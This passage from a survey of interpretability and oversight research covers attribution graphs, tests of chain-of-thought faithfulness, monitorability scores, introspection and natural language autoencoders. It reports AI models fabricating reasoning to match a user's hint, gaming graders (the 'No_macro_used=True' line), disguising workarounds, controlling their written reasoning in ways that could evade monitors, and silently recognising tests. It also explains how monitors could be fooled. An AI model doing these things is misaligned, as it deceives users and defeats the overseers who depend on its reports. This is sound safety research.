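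Haiku's explanation is a correct way to add, and a user would have no reason to doubt it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training data, separately from learning to do arithmetic. Nothing in training forced the explanation to match the method. The graph covers only part of the computation, so it can't rule out that carrying plays some role, but the paths the researchers could trace and change were not the ones in Haiku's explanation.

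### Working backwards from a user's hint

In the addition example, the explanation came after the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also looked at a chain of thought, which comes before it.

Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't work out that cosine directly. The user said they had solved the problem by hand and got 4. In its written reasoning, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated the value. In the graph, 0.8 came from features for the user's 4 and for division by 5. The model had worked backward from the suggested answer to find the intermediate value that would lead to it.

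Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written reasoning changed to reach the new one. For the square root of 0.64, which Haiku could work out, the graph showed a real calculation, and a wrong hint did not change the result.

This is sycophancy, and the graph partly explains how it happened. It showed how the hint entered the calculation, but not why the model relied on the hint, which probably depends on attention. When the researchers chose the problem, they also had a good idea of what they would find. Finding such a case among ordinary conversations would be much harder.

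### Where graphs give little or no explanation

Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method worked on them. By their estimate, it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the graphs covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One reason is that the transcoder leaves out some of the model's computation. For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model. The effect on a graph can be larger, because any path that reaches an error term stops there. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, 39% of the influence on the output started in error terms. On unusual text, a graph can fail to explain the output at all. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled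 words were error terms, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Frozen attention causes a different kind of failure. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku supplies "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found the right word to copy. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph indicates that features on option B led the model to answer "B", but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer.

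Graphs also omit inactive features, even if the answer depended on their being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers have to know that these features would have been active had the name been unfamiliar. They found the features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

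Reading a graph takes skill and time. Lindsey and colleagues could often spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture within one to two hours, but checking it could take longer. Each graph explains one token of one response, and the explanation may not carry over to similar prompts because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

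Finally, the stand-in may respond differently from the original when researchers change something inside it. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a good but far from exact correlation of 0.72 with the effect of turning the first feature off in the original model. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later and then diverged. With the largest dictionaries, errors built up slightly faster for ordinary transcoders than for cross-layer ones. But cross-layer transcoders can merge repeated steps into one feature, which gives the stand-in a different causal structure from the original. In the Copenhagen example, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer version cannot show.

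For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that if researchers use the method and find no problems in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model is safe. A graph that reveals a hidden step, and whose predictions prove correct in the original model, is much more informative than a graph that reveals nothing.

### Open tools and larger models

At first, only Anthropic could trace Claude, and outsiders had to build their own tools to trace other models. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released tools that outsiders could use, described in its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Participants in the company's fellowship programme wrote a library for making and testing attribution graphs. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can make and annotate graphs without writing code. The first supported models included Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's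 Llama-3.2-1b, both very small by commercial standards.

The release did not include Anthropic's system for training cross-layer transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open one, which was used to train a transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Compression cut the space needed for stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. In the resulting graphs, about 80% of the influence from prompt to answer passed through features rather than error terms. The open system makes the method available to university laboratories, but the models they can study this way are still small, and the graphs still treat attention patterns as fixed.

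In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced larger models by using individual MLP neurons instead of transcoders. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the analyses on Qwen3 32B. Using the neurons themselves avoids reconstruction error, but the method still treats attention patterns as fixed.

### Automating the reading

ADAG also automates most of the work that took Anthropic's researchers hours. It calculates which prompt tokens raised each neuron's activation and which outputs the neuron promoted. It then groups neurons that behave alike across a set of prompts, though a person still chooses the number of groups. Language models write and score a description of each group.

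On the Dallas question, this method recovered the route through Texas without anyone reading the graph. Turning off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The groups span many prompts, so the analysis depends less on a single example.

Arora and colleagues then applied the system to a prompt in which the user complains of the model's "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over and is in a hurry. Llama sometimes gives the dangerous advice to take all five. An automated judge rated 28% of the unmodified model's responses harmful. The system identified two groups of neurons that affected this rate. Turning off 23 neurons that responded to the word "ridiculous" lowered it to 12%, and doubling their activations raised it to 90%. Turning off 13 neurons labelled as a safety response to "pills" raised it to 88%,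 although about a fifth of those responses were incoherent.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a simpler method. They gave GPT-5 mini descriptions of the features in a graph and asked it to sort them into supernodes, which cost about $0.05 for a small graph and $0.60 for a large one. On graphs of Gemma-2-2B answering 100 questions like the Dallas one, GPT-5 mini found the intermediate state or country 97 times. It missed the relevant features in two of the remaining graphs, and the third contained none. Amplifying the supernodes it found made the correct answer more likely and suppressing them made it less likely, so the two-step route is not limited to Haiku or to the Dallas question.

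These questions are the easiest kind to check, because the researchers already knew what the middle step should be. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to reveal the structure that people had found by hand. GPT-5 mini also received neither the edges nor each feature's location in the model, so it sorted features by meaning and did not trace how they interact.

Labels that take little effort to produce let researchers search for mechanisms that nobody had thought to look for. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text, had another model pick out ten, and judged two of them interesting. In one, Gemma completed a sentence about a highway that follows "the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". This looks like the planning seen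 in Haiku's poem, but the team presents it as an untested lead.

### Explaining attention and longer reasoning

Four months after the original work, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) began to supply its missing explanation of attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score comes from multiplying information at one position by information at another, so it can be split into contributions from pairs of features. The difficulty is the number of pairs, since 235 active features at each of two positions give more than 55,000 pairs for a single attention head.

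Others have tried to make attention simpler. *Complete Replacement Models*, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, replace attention as well as the MLPs, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs made with them for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trained GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. Explaining 90% of the effect carried by an edge then took 3.4 times fewer attention heads. But this explains the retrained model, so it doesn't help anyone who needs to examine a model already in use.

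Researchers have also extended circuit tracing beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that process images and text, though human experts must still work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the local replacement model to image generators.

For models that reason at length, the most serious of the original limits may be that each graph explains only one output token. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, and nobody could read a separate graph for each. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens and combines the results into a graph for each sentence. This leaves a manageable amount to read, but it can miss influences on the tokens it skips.

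## Written reasoning as evidence, 2025 to 2026

### Why a model may need to write

Reading a model's chain of thought takes far less work than tracing its computation through attribution graphs, and a second language model can do the reading. What the reader learns depends on whether the model used the text to reach its answer.

A transformer passes information only from earlier layers to later ones, so writing out its reasoning lets it reuse intermediate results. A result computed in layer 70 can affect layer 71, at the same position or a later one, but layer 5 can use it only if the model writes it down as a token, which then enters at the first layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore describe written reasoning as a form of working memory.

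Suppose a model has 80 layers and uses four of them for each step of a calculation. If each step depends on the one before, the model can do 20 steps before it has to produce a token, however long the prompt is. It can't solve a problem with 50 such steps unless it writes down intermediate results and continues from them. Steps that don't depend on one another can run in parallel, so a problem with many steps may need no writing if its longest chain of dependent steps is short.

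This argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. A model could in principle use ordinary words to mean something else, although current models learned to write from human text and mostly use words as people do. A model may also write out the steps it needs but omit what led it to choose them, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it worked backwards from a user's suggested answer.

### Planted hints

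Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D, they know the cue made a difference and check whether the chain of thought describes its influence.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) ran this test on exam questions from the large MMLU dataset. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the cue's influence in 59% of the cases where it had switched its answer, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. All three reasoning models in the study did much better than every ordinary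 model, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, someone relying on R1's text would have missed the cue in about two of every five switched answers.

The rate also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test that used only harmful hints would have made R1 look almost perfectly faithful. This pattern is a problem for oversight because R1 rarely disclosed the shortcuts that work, which are the ones a model has the most incentive to use.

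Planted hints are artificial, and a model might respond to them differently than to influences in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids them by using pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't have reached both answers through the reasoning it wrote. The study found rates of such rationalisation of 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Reasoning models were far more faithful, but not entirely so.

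In most of these tests, the model needs very little reasoning to follow the influence. When the prompt includes a professor's opinion, for example, the model can copy that answer without writing anything down. The results are therefore good evidence that a chain of thought can leave out a simple bias, but much weaker evidence that it would leave out a long plan.

### The joint paper of July 2025

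Korbak and colleagues based their case for reading written reasoning on this difference. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed their paper. They proposed chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour so that the developer can block or review the action.

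Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning might work as evidence. On hard tasks, a model may be unable to succeed without writing its reasoning down, which they call necessity. On easier tasks, it may write its reasoning down anyway, which they call propensity. Propensity has already been useful because models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. But this tendency can disappear, so Korbak and colleagues put more weight on necessity.

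Models' need to reason in writing protects people only if that reasoning stays in language people can read and the most dangerous behaviour requires long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think the second condition is likely to hold for sabotage, or for a model secretly copying itself out of a company's systems, because both require planning and avoiding detection. They leave open whether it holds for the most serious harms in general. As companies trust models with more high-stakes tasks, a single bad decision could do damage without any planning.

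They warn that the opportunity is fragile. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning legible, and the text may drift from ordinary English as companies scale up this training. New architectures could let models do long reasoning internally. More capable models might detect the monitor and hide what reasoning they can. Training pressure on written reasoning can also make it less informative. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises this concern and reports that written reasoning was exposed to such pressure in around 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes.

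Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier version. They accepted that a small loss of monitorability might be justified if the change made a model much safer. They made no recommendation on whether to show users the full chain of thought. Users could report problems in it, but showing it would put companies under pressure to make it look good.

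### How much a model can do without writing

Other researchers tested the necessity argument by making the hints harder to use. A hint might take several steps to work out instead of giving the answer directly. Among 21,272 responses in which the hint was too complex to use without written reasoning, they found only three in which a model may have failed to show its steps. This strongly supports the argument, at least for models that nobody had trained or told to hide their work.

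How much protection that gives depends on how hard "too hard" is. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured this with their colleagues on 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. They prevented each model from writing any reasoning before its answer, gave it questions from 43 benchmarks and estimated how long a person would need for each question. They then fitted a curve to the results:

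P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are numbers fitted for each model. A model's horizon is the t at which its success rate is 50%. This happens when b log t equals a.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. The horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). If the trend continued, by 2030 models could do about 25 minutes' worth of human reasoning without writing it down. Ward and colleagues think three minutes may be enough to judge whether a situation looks like a test or decide whether to comply with an instruction, but probably not to work out a long-term plan for gaining power.

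They describe these figures as a lower bound, because reasoning models are not used to answering immediately and might do better with practice. The human times are also uncertain, because Claude Opus 4.7 estimated them for some benchmarks. The horizon measures what a model could do silently, though some models write out reasoning they don't need.

### Scoring what a monitor can detect

Monitorability is easier to measure than faithfulness because researchers only need to know one fact about the model's behaviour and check whether a monitor can work it out from the text. Measuring faithfulness would require knowing everything that produced the answer.

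OpenAI's evaluations, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025, test a monitor with three kinds of task. In the first, the researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model's answer. In the second, they ask which steps the model took, for example on a maths problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. In the third, they ask about a property of the result that they can check separately, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

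The main score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same metric, defines it as the true positive rate times the true negative rate:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Take 200 responses to coding tasks, of which 100 cheat and 100 are honest. The true positive rate is the share of cheating responses that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest ones it leaves alone. These invented monitors would score as follows:

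| What the monitor flags | TPR | TNR | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of each group, at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 80 cheating and 10 honest responses | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Multiplying the two rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by always giving the same verdict. If only 2 of the 200 responses involved cheating, a monitor that flagged nothing would score 99% on ordinary accuracy.

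Suppose a newer model writes no reasoning in 40 of its 100 cheating responses, and the monitor misses all of these. The monitor still catches 80% of the other 60, or 48. With the same true negative rate, the score falls to 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.43, even though the reasoning the model does write is as revealing as before.

A monitor with a high score may still not be useful in practice. If a model cheats in one response in 1,000, the monitor in the last row of the table would catch 80 of the 100 cheats in 100,000 responses and raise 9,990 false alarms. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Korbak and colleagues point out that this many false alarms may be acceptable if the developer can easily have the model try again, but would overwhelm anyone who had to investigate each flag.

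The score also depends on the monitor reading the text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes text that omits the relevant information, text that includes it but is hard to understand, and clear text that the monitor misjudges. All three lower g-mean², but a better monitor can't recover information that was left out. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, offers a check that needs no special test environment. A language model grades the text for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). However, a fluent argument that played no part in producing the answer could score well on both.

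### Which sentences determine the answer

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing the text and letting the model continue. *Lie to Me* describes early work of this kind on Claude models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same answer without half its reasoning, it probably didn't need that half. If an inserted mistake has no effect, the model may not be relying on that step. If a paraphrase with the same meaning changes the answer, the exact wording mattered.

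The same idea can be applied to a single sentence. A researcher cuts the text off just before the sentence, adds one with a different meaning in its place, and has the model finish the response many times. The model also finishes the response many times with the original sentence in place. If the model answers "B" in 90 of 100 runs with the original and 30 of 100 with the replacement, the sentence shifted the probability of "B" by 60 percentage points. If the numbers are 90 and 88, the sentence had little effect, even if it sounds important.

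When editing or removing a reasoning step has little effect on the answer, the result can be misleading, because the model may notice the change and correct it, or repeat the missing step a few sentences later. An edit can also produce text unlike anything the model would write by itself. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* adds two broader measures, draft reliance and draft–answer consistency, to check whether the final answer depends on the reasoning before it. *Lie to Me* concludes that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning, so researchers can't assume that a few tested examples represent the rest.

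Researchers may not be able to tell where a sentence came from, even if it has a large effect. A sentence-level test would presumably have identified Haiku's made-up cosine as a real step without linking it to the user's hint. Korbak and colleagues suggest comparing the parts of the text that a monitor flags as important with those that stand out when researchers examine the model's internal states.

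### GPT-6 Astra reveals less

OpenAI had earlier described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model on 3 September, reports that chain-of-thought monitorability decreased substantially.

The company compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at several levels of reasoning effort, using Sol as the monitor. On average, Astra's chains of thought scored lower than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also wrote little or no reasoning more often than Sol did. At medium effort, Astra scored lower in almost every test environment.

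The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but not in every case. In tests of destructive actions and of health questions involving a patient's opinion, OpenAI's change shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change. A reader would have had trouble detecting the change's influence, as with the loan decisions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more openly described it as getting round the constraint. OpenAI does not consider Astra's wording necessarily deliberate.

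Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. On some health questions, this was because Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often. In another test, where both models leaked the same confidential figures, Astra was easier to catch because it hid them less skilfully.

OpenAI also measured how well a model can control the form of its written reasoning when a user asks. The test pairs ordinary benchmark questions with instructions such as reasoning only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. A low score is reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning when asked is less likely to be able to disguise it. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, when told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight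 crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

Answering that question required only recalling a name. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring on harder tasks, Astra sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no evidence that the model could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. The necessity argument therefore still seems to hold for Astra.

Written reasoning covers less of what Astra can do, because Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models with written reasoning switched off. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can do this way may have grown about tenfold. Ward and colleagues found a length of three minutes for GPT-5.5. A tenfold increase would make that half an hour, more than their trend predicted for 2030. The two estimates come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but the trend may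 already be out of date.

### What OpenAI thinks happened

In its launch announcement, OpenAI attributed the decline to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. OpenAI described the finding as based on tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, but omitted that Astra also scored lower in the evaluations that did not ask it to hide anything.

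The company doesn't yet know why Astra gained so much control. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. Control increased during reinforcement learning and correlated with the ability to solve problems without writing, so the two may have a common cause.

The architecture is another possible explanation. Reece (2026), in *Astra*, recounts a report by The Information that Astra uses recurrent depth, which runs information through the same block of layers several times. In the 80-layer example, going through the stack twice would allow 40 dependent steps before the model had to write, instead of 20. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring was getting weaker "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". In the system card, OpenAI also says it is quite confident that architecture does not explain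 the increase in control. It does not say the same about the increase in what Astra can do without writing, where recurrent depth would be most likely to help.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because other tests suggested that it behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. An automated monitor assigned the flags, so a model that reveals less could receive fewer for the same conduct. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because many serious flags concern visible actions such as deleting someone's data. Counts of deception and concealed uncertainty were also lower for Astra, but this problem affects them more.

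Anthropic tests its models for similar abilities. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, has sections on evasive abilities and on control over the chain of thought (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models to be monitorable improved their scores across several settings, including for models whose monitorability had already degraded. Nobody has established whether the gains last through further training or hold up when a model tries to evade its monitor. OpenAI has said that it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is also investigating monitors that read activations instead of text.

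## Translating activations into sentences, late 2025 to May 2026

### Asking the model directly

If models could report what their activations contain, researchers would have little need for other tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku described its own arithmetic incorrectly, but models may still have some access to their internal states. This is hard to test because researchers usually don't know the true state. One way around this is to insert a known state into the model's activations.

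Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect concepts injected into their activations, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey took the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector to the residual stream and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought and name the concept, and it had to notice the thought before it had written anything from which it could infer the concept.

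Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial models reported one. To test whether the injected vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The number of yes answers did not rise.

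In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to reply with an out-of-place word such as "bread" and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected "bread" into the activations before the forced reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for saying it. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations and not only on the text.

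Later work found similar abilities in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at one strength, with no false alarms. When the researchers removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Models may therefore detect more than they report, perhaps because their training teaches them to deny having thoughts. *Latent Introspection* supports this possibility with a model that denied the injection in its output, although the logit lens found signs of detection in its residual stream. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection works in AI models raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms.

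Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned what the models were detecting. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt describing the model as obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Claude's pattern of results, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. They still failed to distinguish the two cases when "the prompt was manipulated" was an available answer. This suggests that the models detect something unusual but not that it happened inside them. The circuit described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* is consistent with this interpretation, since it responds to disturbances in many directions, and naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

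Singh and colleagues could not run their test on Claude because outsiders can't inject anything into its activations. Even if Claude passed, a model's denial that anything is wrong would still be weak evidence, because Opus 4.1 missed about four in five injections.

### Activation oracles

Researchers can instead fine-tune a copy of the model under study, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) explains that the oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token. The software rescales the activation and adds it to the oracle's residual stream at that token's position, after the second layer. The oracle then writes its answer like any other language model.

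To train an oracle, researchers need questions with known answers, which they get by controlling the text the activations come from. For example, they might tell a model to bring quantum mechanics into its next reply, record activations from later in the conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about what the model is doing. They can also train the oracle to predict the words before or after a recorded activation.

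In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can train an oracle only on cases where they can find out what the activation encodes. This limits the method, because auditors want to use the oracle on the other cases and have to hope that the training carries over.

The question can also suggest an answer. If an auditor asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle may guess yes because the question makes it plausible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded a question, the scores of the oracles they had trained changed by up to 10%. One oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a model's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks. These oracles learned from a single narrow dataset, so better ones probably make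 fewer such mistakes.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a method that needs neither questions nor labels. Slava Chalnev developed a similar one independently. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that pass a description between them:

1. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation stands in for one token, and it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
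2. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and produces a list of numbers meant to match the activation.

With h for the activation, z for the description and AR(z) for the reconstruction, training reduces the average squared error:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Untrained copies can't do this. The verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense, so the researchers begin with supervised training. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to write Opus's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from Opus's answer. Opus is given only the text, so its answers are guesses about what the activation contains.

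The verbalizer then describes new activations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing, which helps keep its text readable.

The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation, h̄:

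FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which occur equally often. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from either one to the average is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The table gives made-up reconstructions of (1, 0). The reconstructions of (0, 1) are the same with the two numbers swapped, so the errors are equal.

| Stage | Reconstruction of (1, 0) | Squared error | FVE |
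|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the average | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0 |
| After the supervised start | (0.84, 0.54) | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| After reinforcement learning | (0.92, 0.39) | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Perfect copy | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Real NLAs typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after initial supervised training and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. For three Claude models, the descriptions also became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

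The formula does not reward a description for being true. A true description can help the reconstructor, but other kinds of description may too.

### Cases from Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot-and-rabbit rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6. At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

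With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, a more precise test, did not change the rhyme. The edited text also mentioned mice repeatedly, so the push may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

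Another experiment avoids that problem. Opus 4.6 received a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The reward for even numbers appeared in the descriptions, however. When the researchers edited them so that even numbers were penalised and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect. The edit reversed the described reward without naming a number to write, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

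The same team used NLAs to find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian, but the NLA descriptions had referred to Russian well before that mention. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model switched to it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

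The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they searched the data and found such examples. This is the most convincing case because anyone with access to the data can check the result without trusting the NLA.

In a third case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed the feature for the tool's answer.

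The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user. That interpretation seems reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

Anthropic has used the method on later models too. Claude Mythos Preview was told to do a training task without macros, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. According to the descriptions, the line was a way to mislead a grader, though the model's output never mentioned one. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that researchers found similar unspoken reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

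### Does the model know it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make safety tests less reliable predictors of how the model will behave in ordinary use. If a model refuses to do something harmful because it suspects a test, the refusal is weak evidence of what it would do otherwise. Developers can count the cases where a model writes down its suspicion, but that count misses any suspicions it may have had without writing them down.

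One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model judged whether each description referred to a test. A transcript counted as aware if any of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated judge on 97% of them.

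Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often the method found signs that the model suspected it was being tested: on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark; in 16% of tests of whether it would take destructive actions while coding; and in under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. In the destructive-action tests, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

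Nobody can look up what the model really believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as it should:

- It was mostly higher on tests than on real use. Ten of 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote down any suspicion. Of 50 internal coding sessions, the method flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.
- It rose on all six evaluations tried when the researchers steered the model's activations towards the idea of being tested, and fell when they steered the other way.
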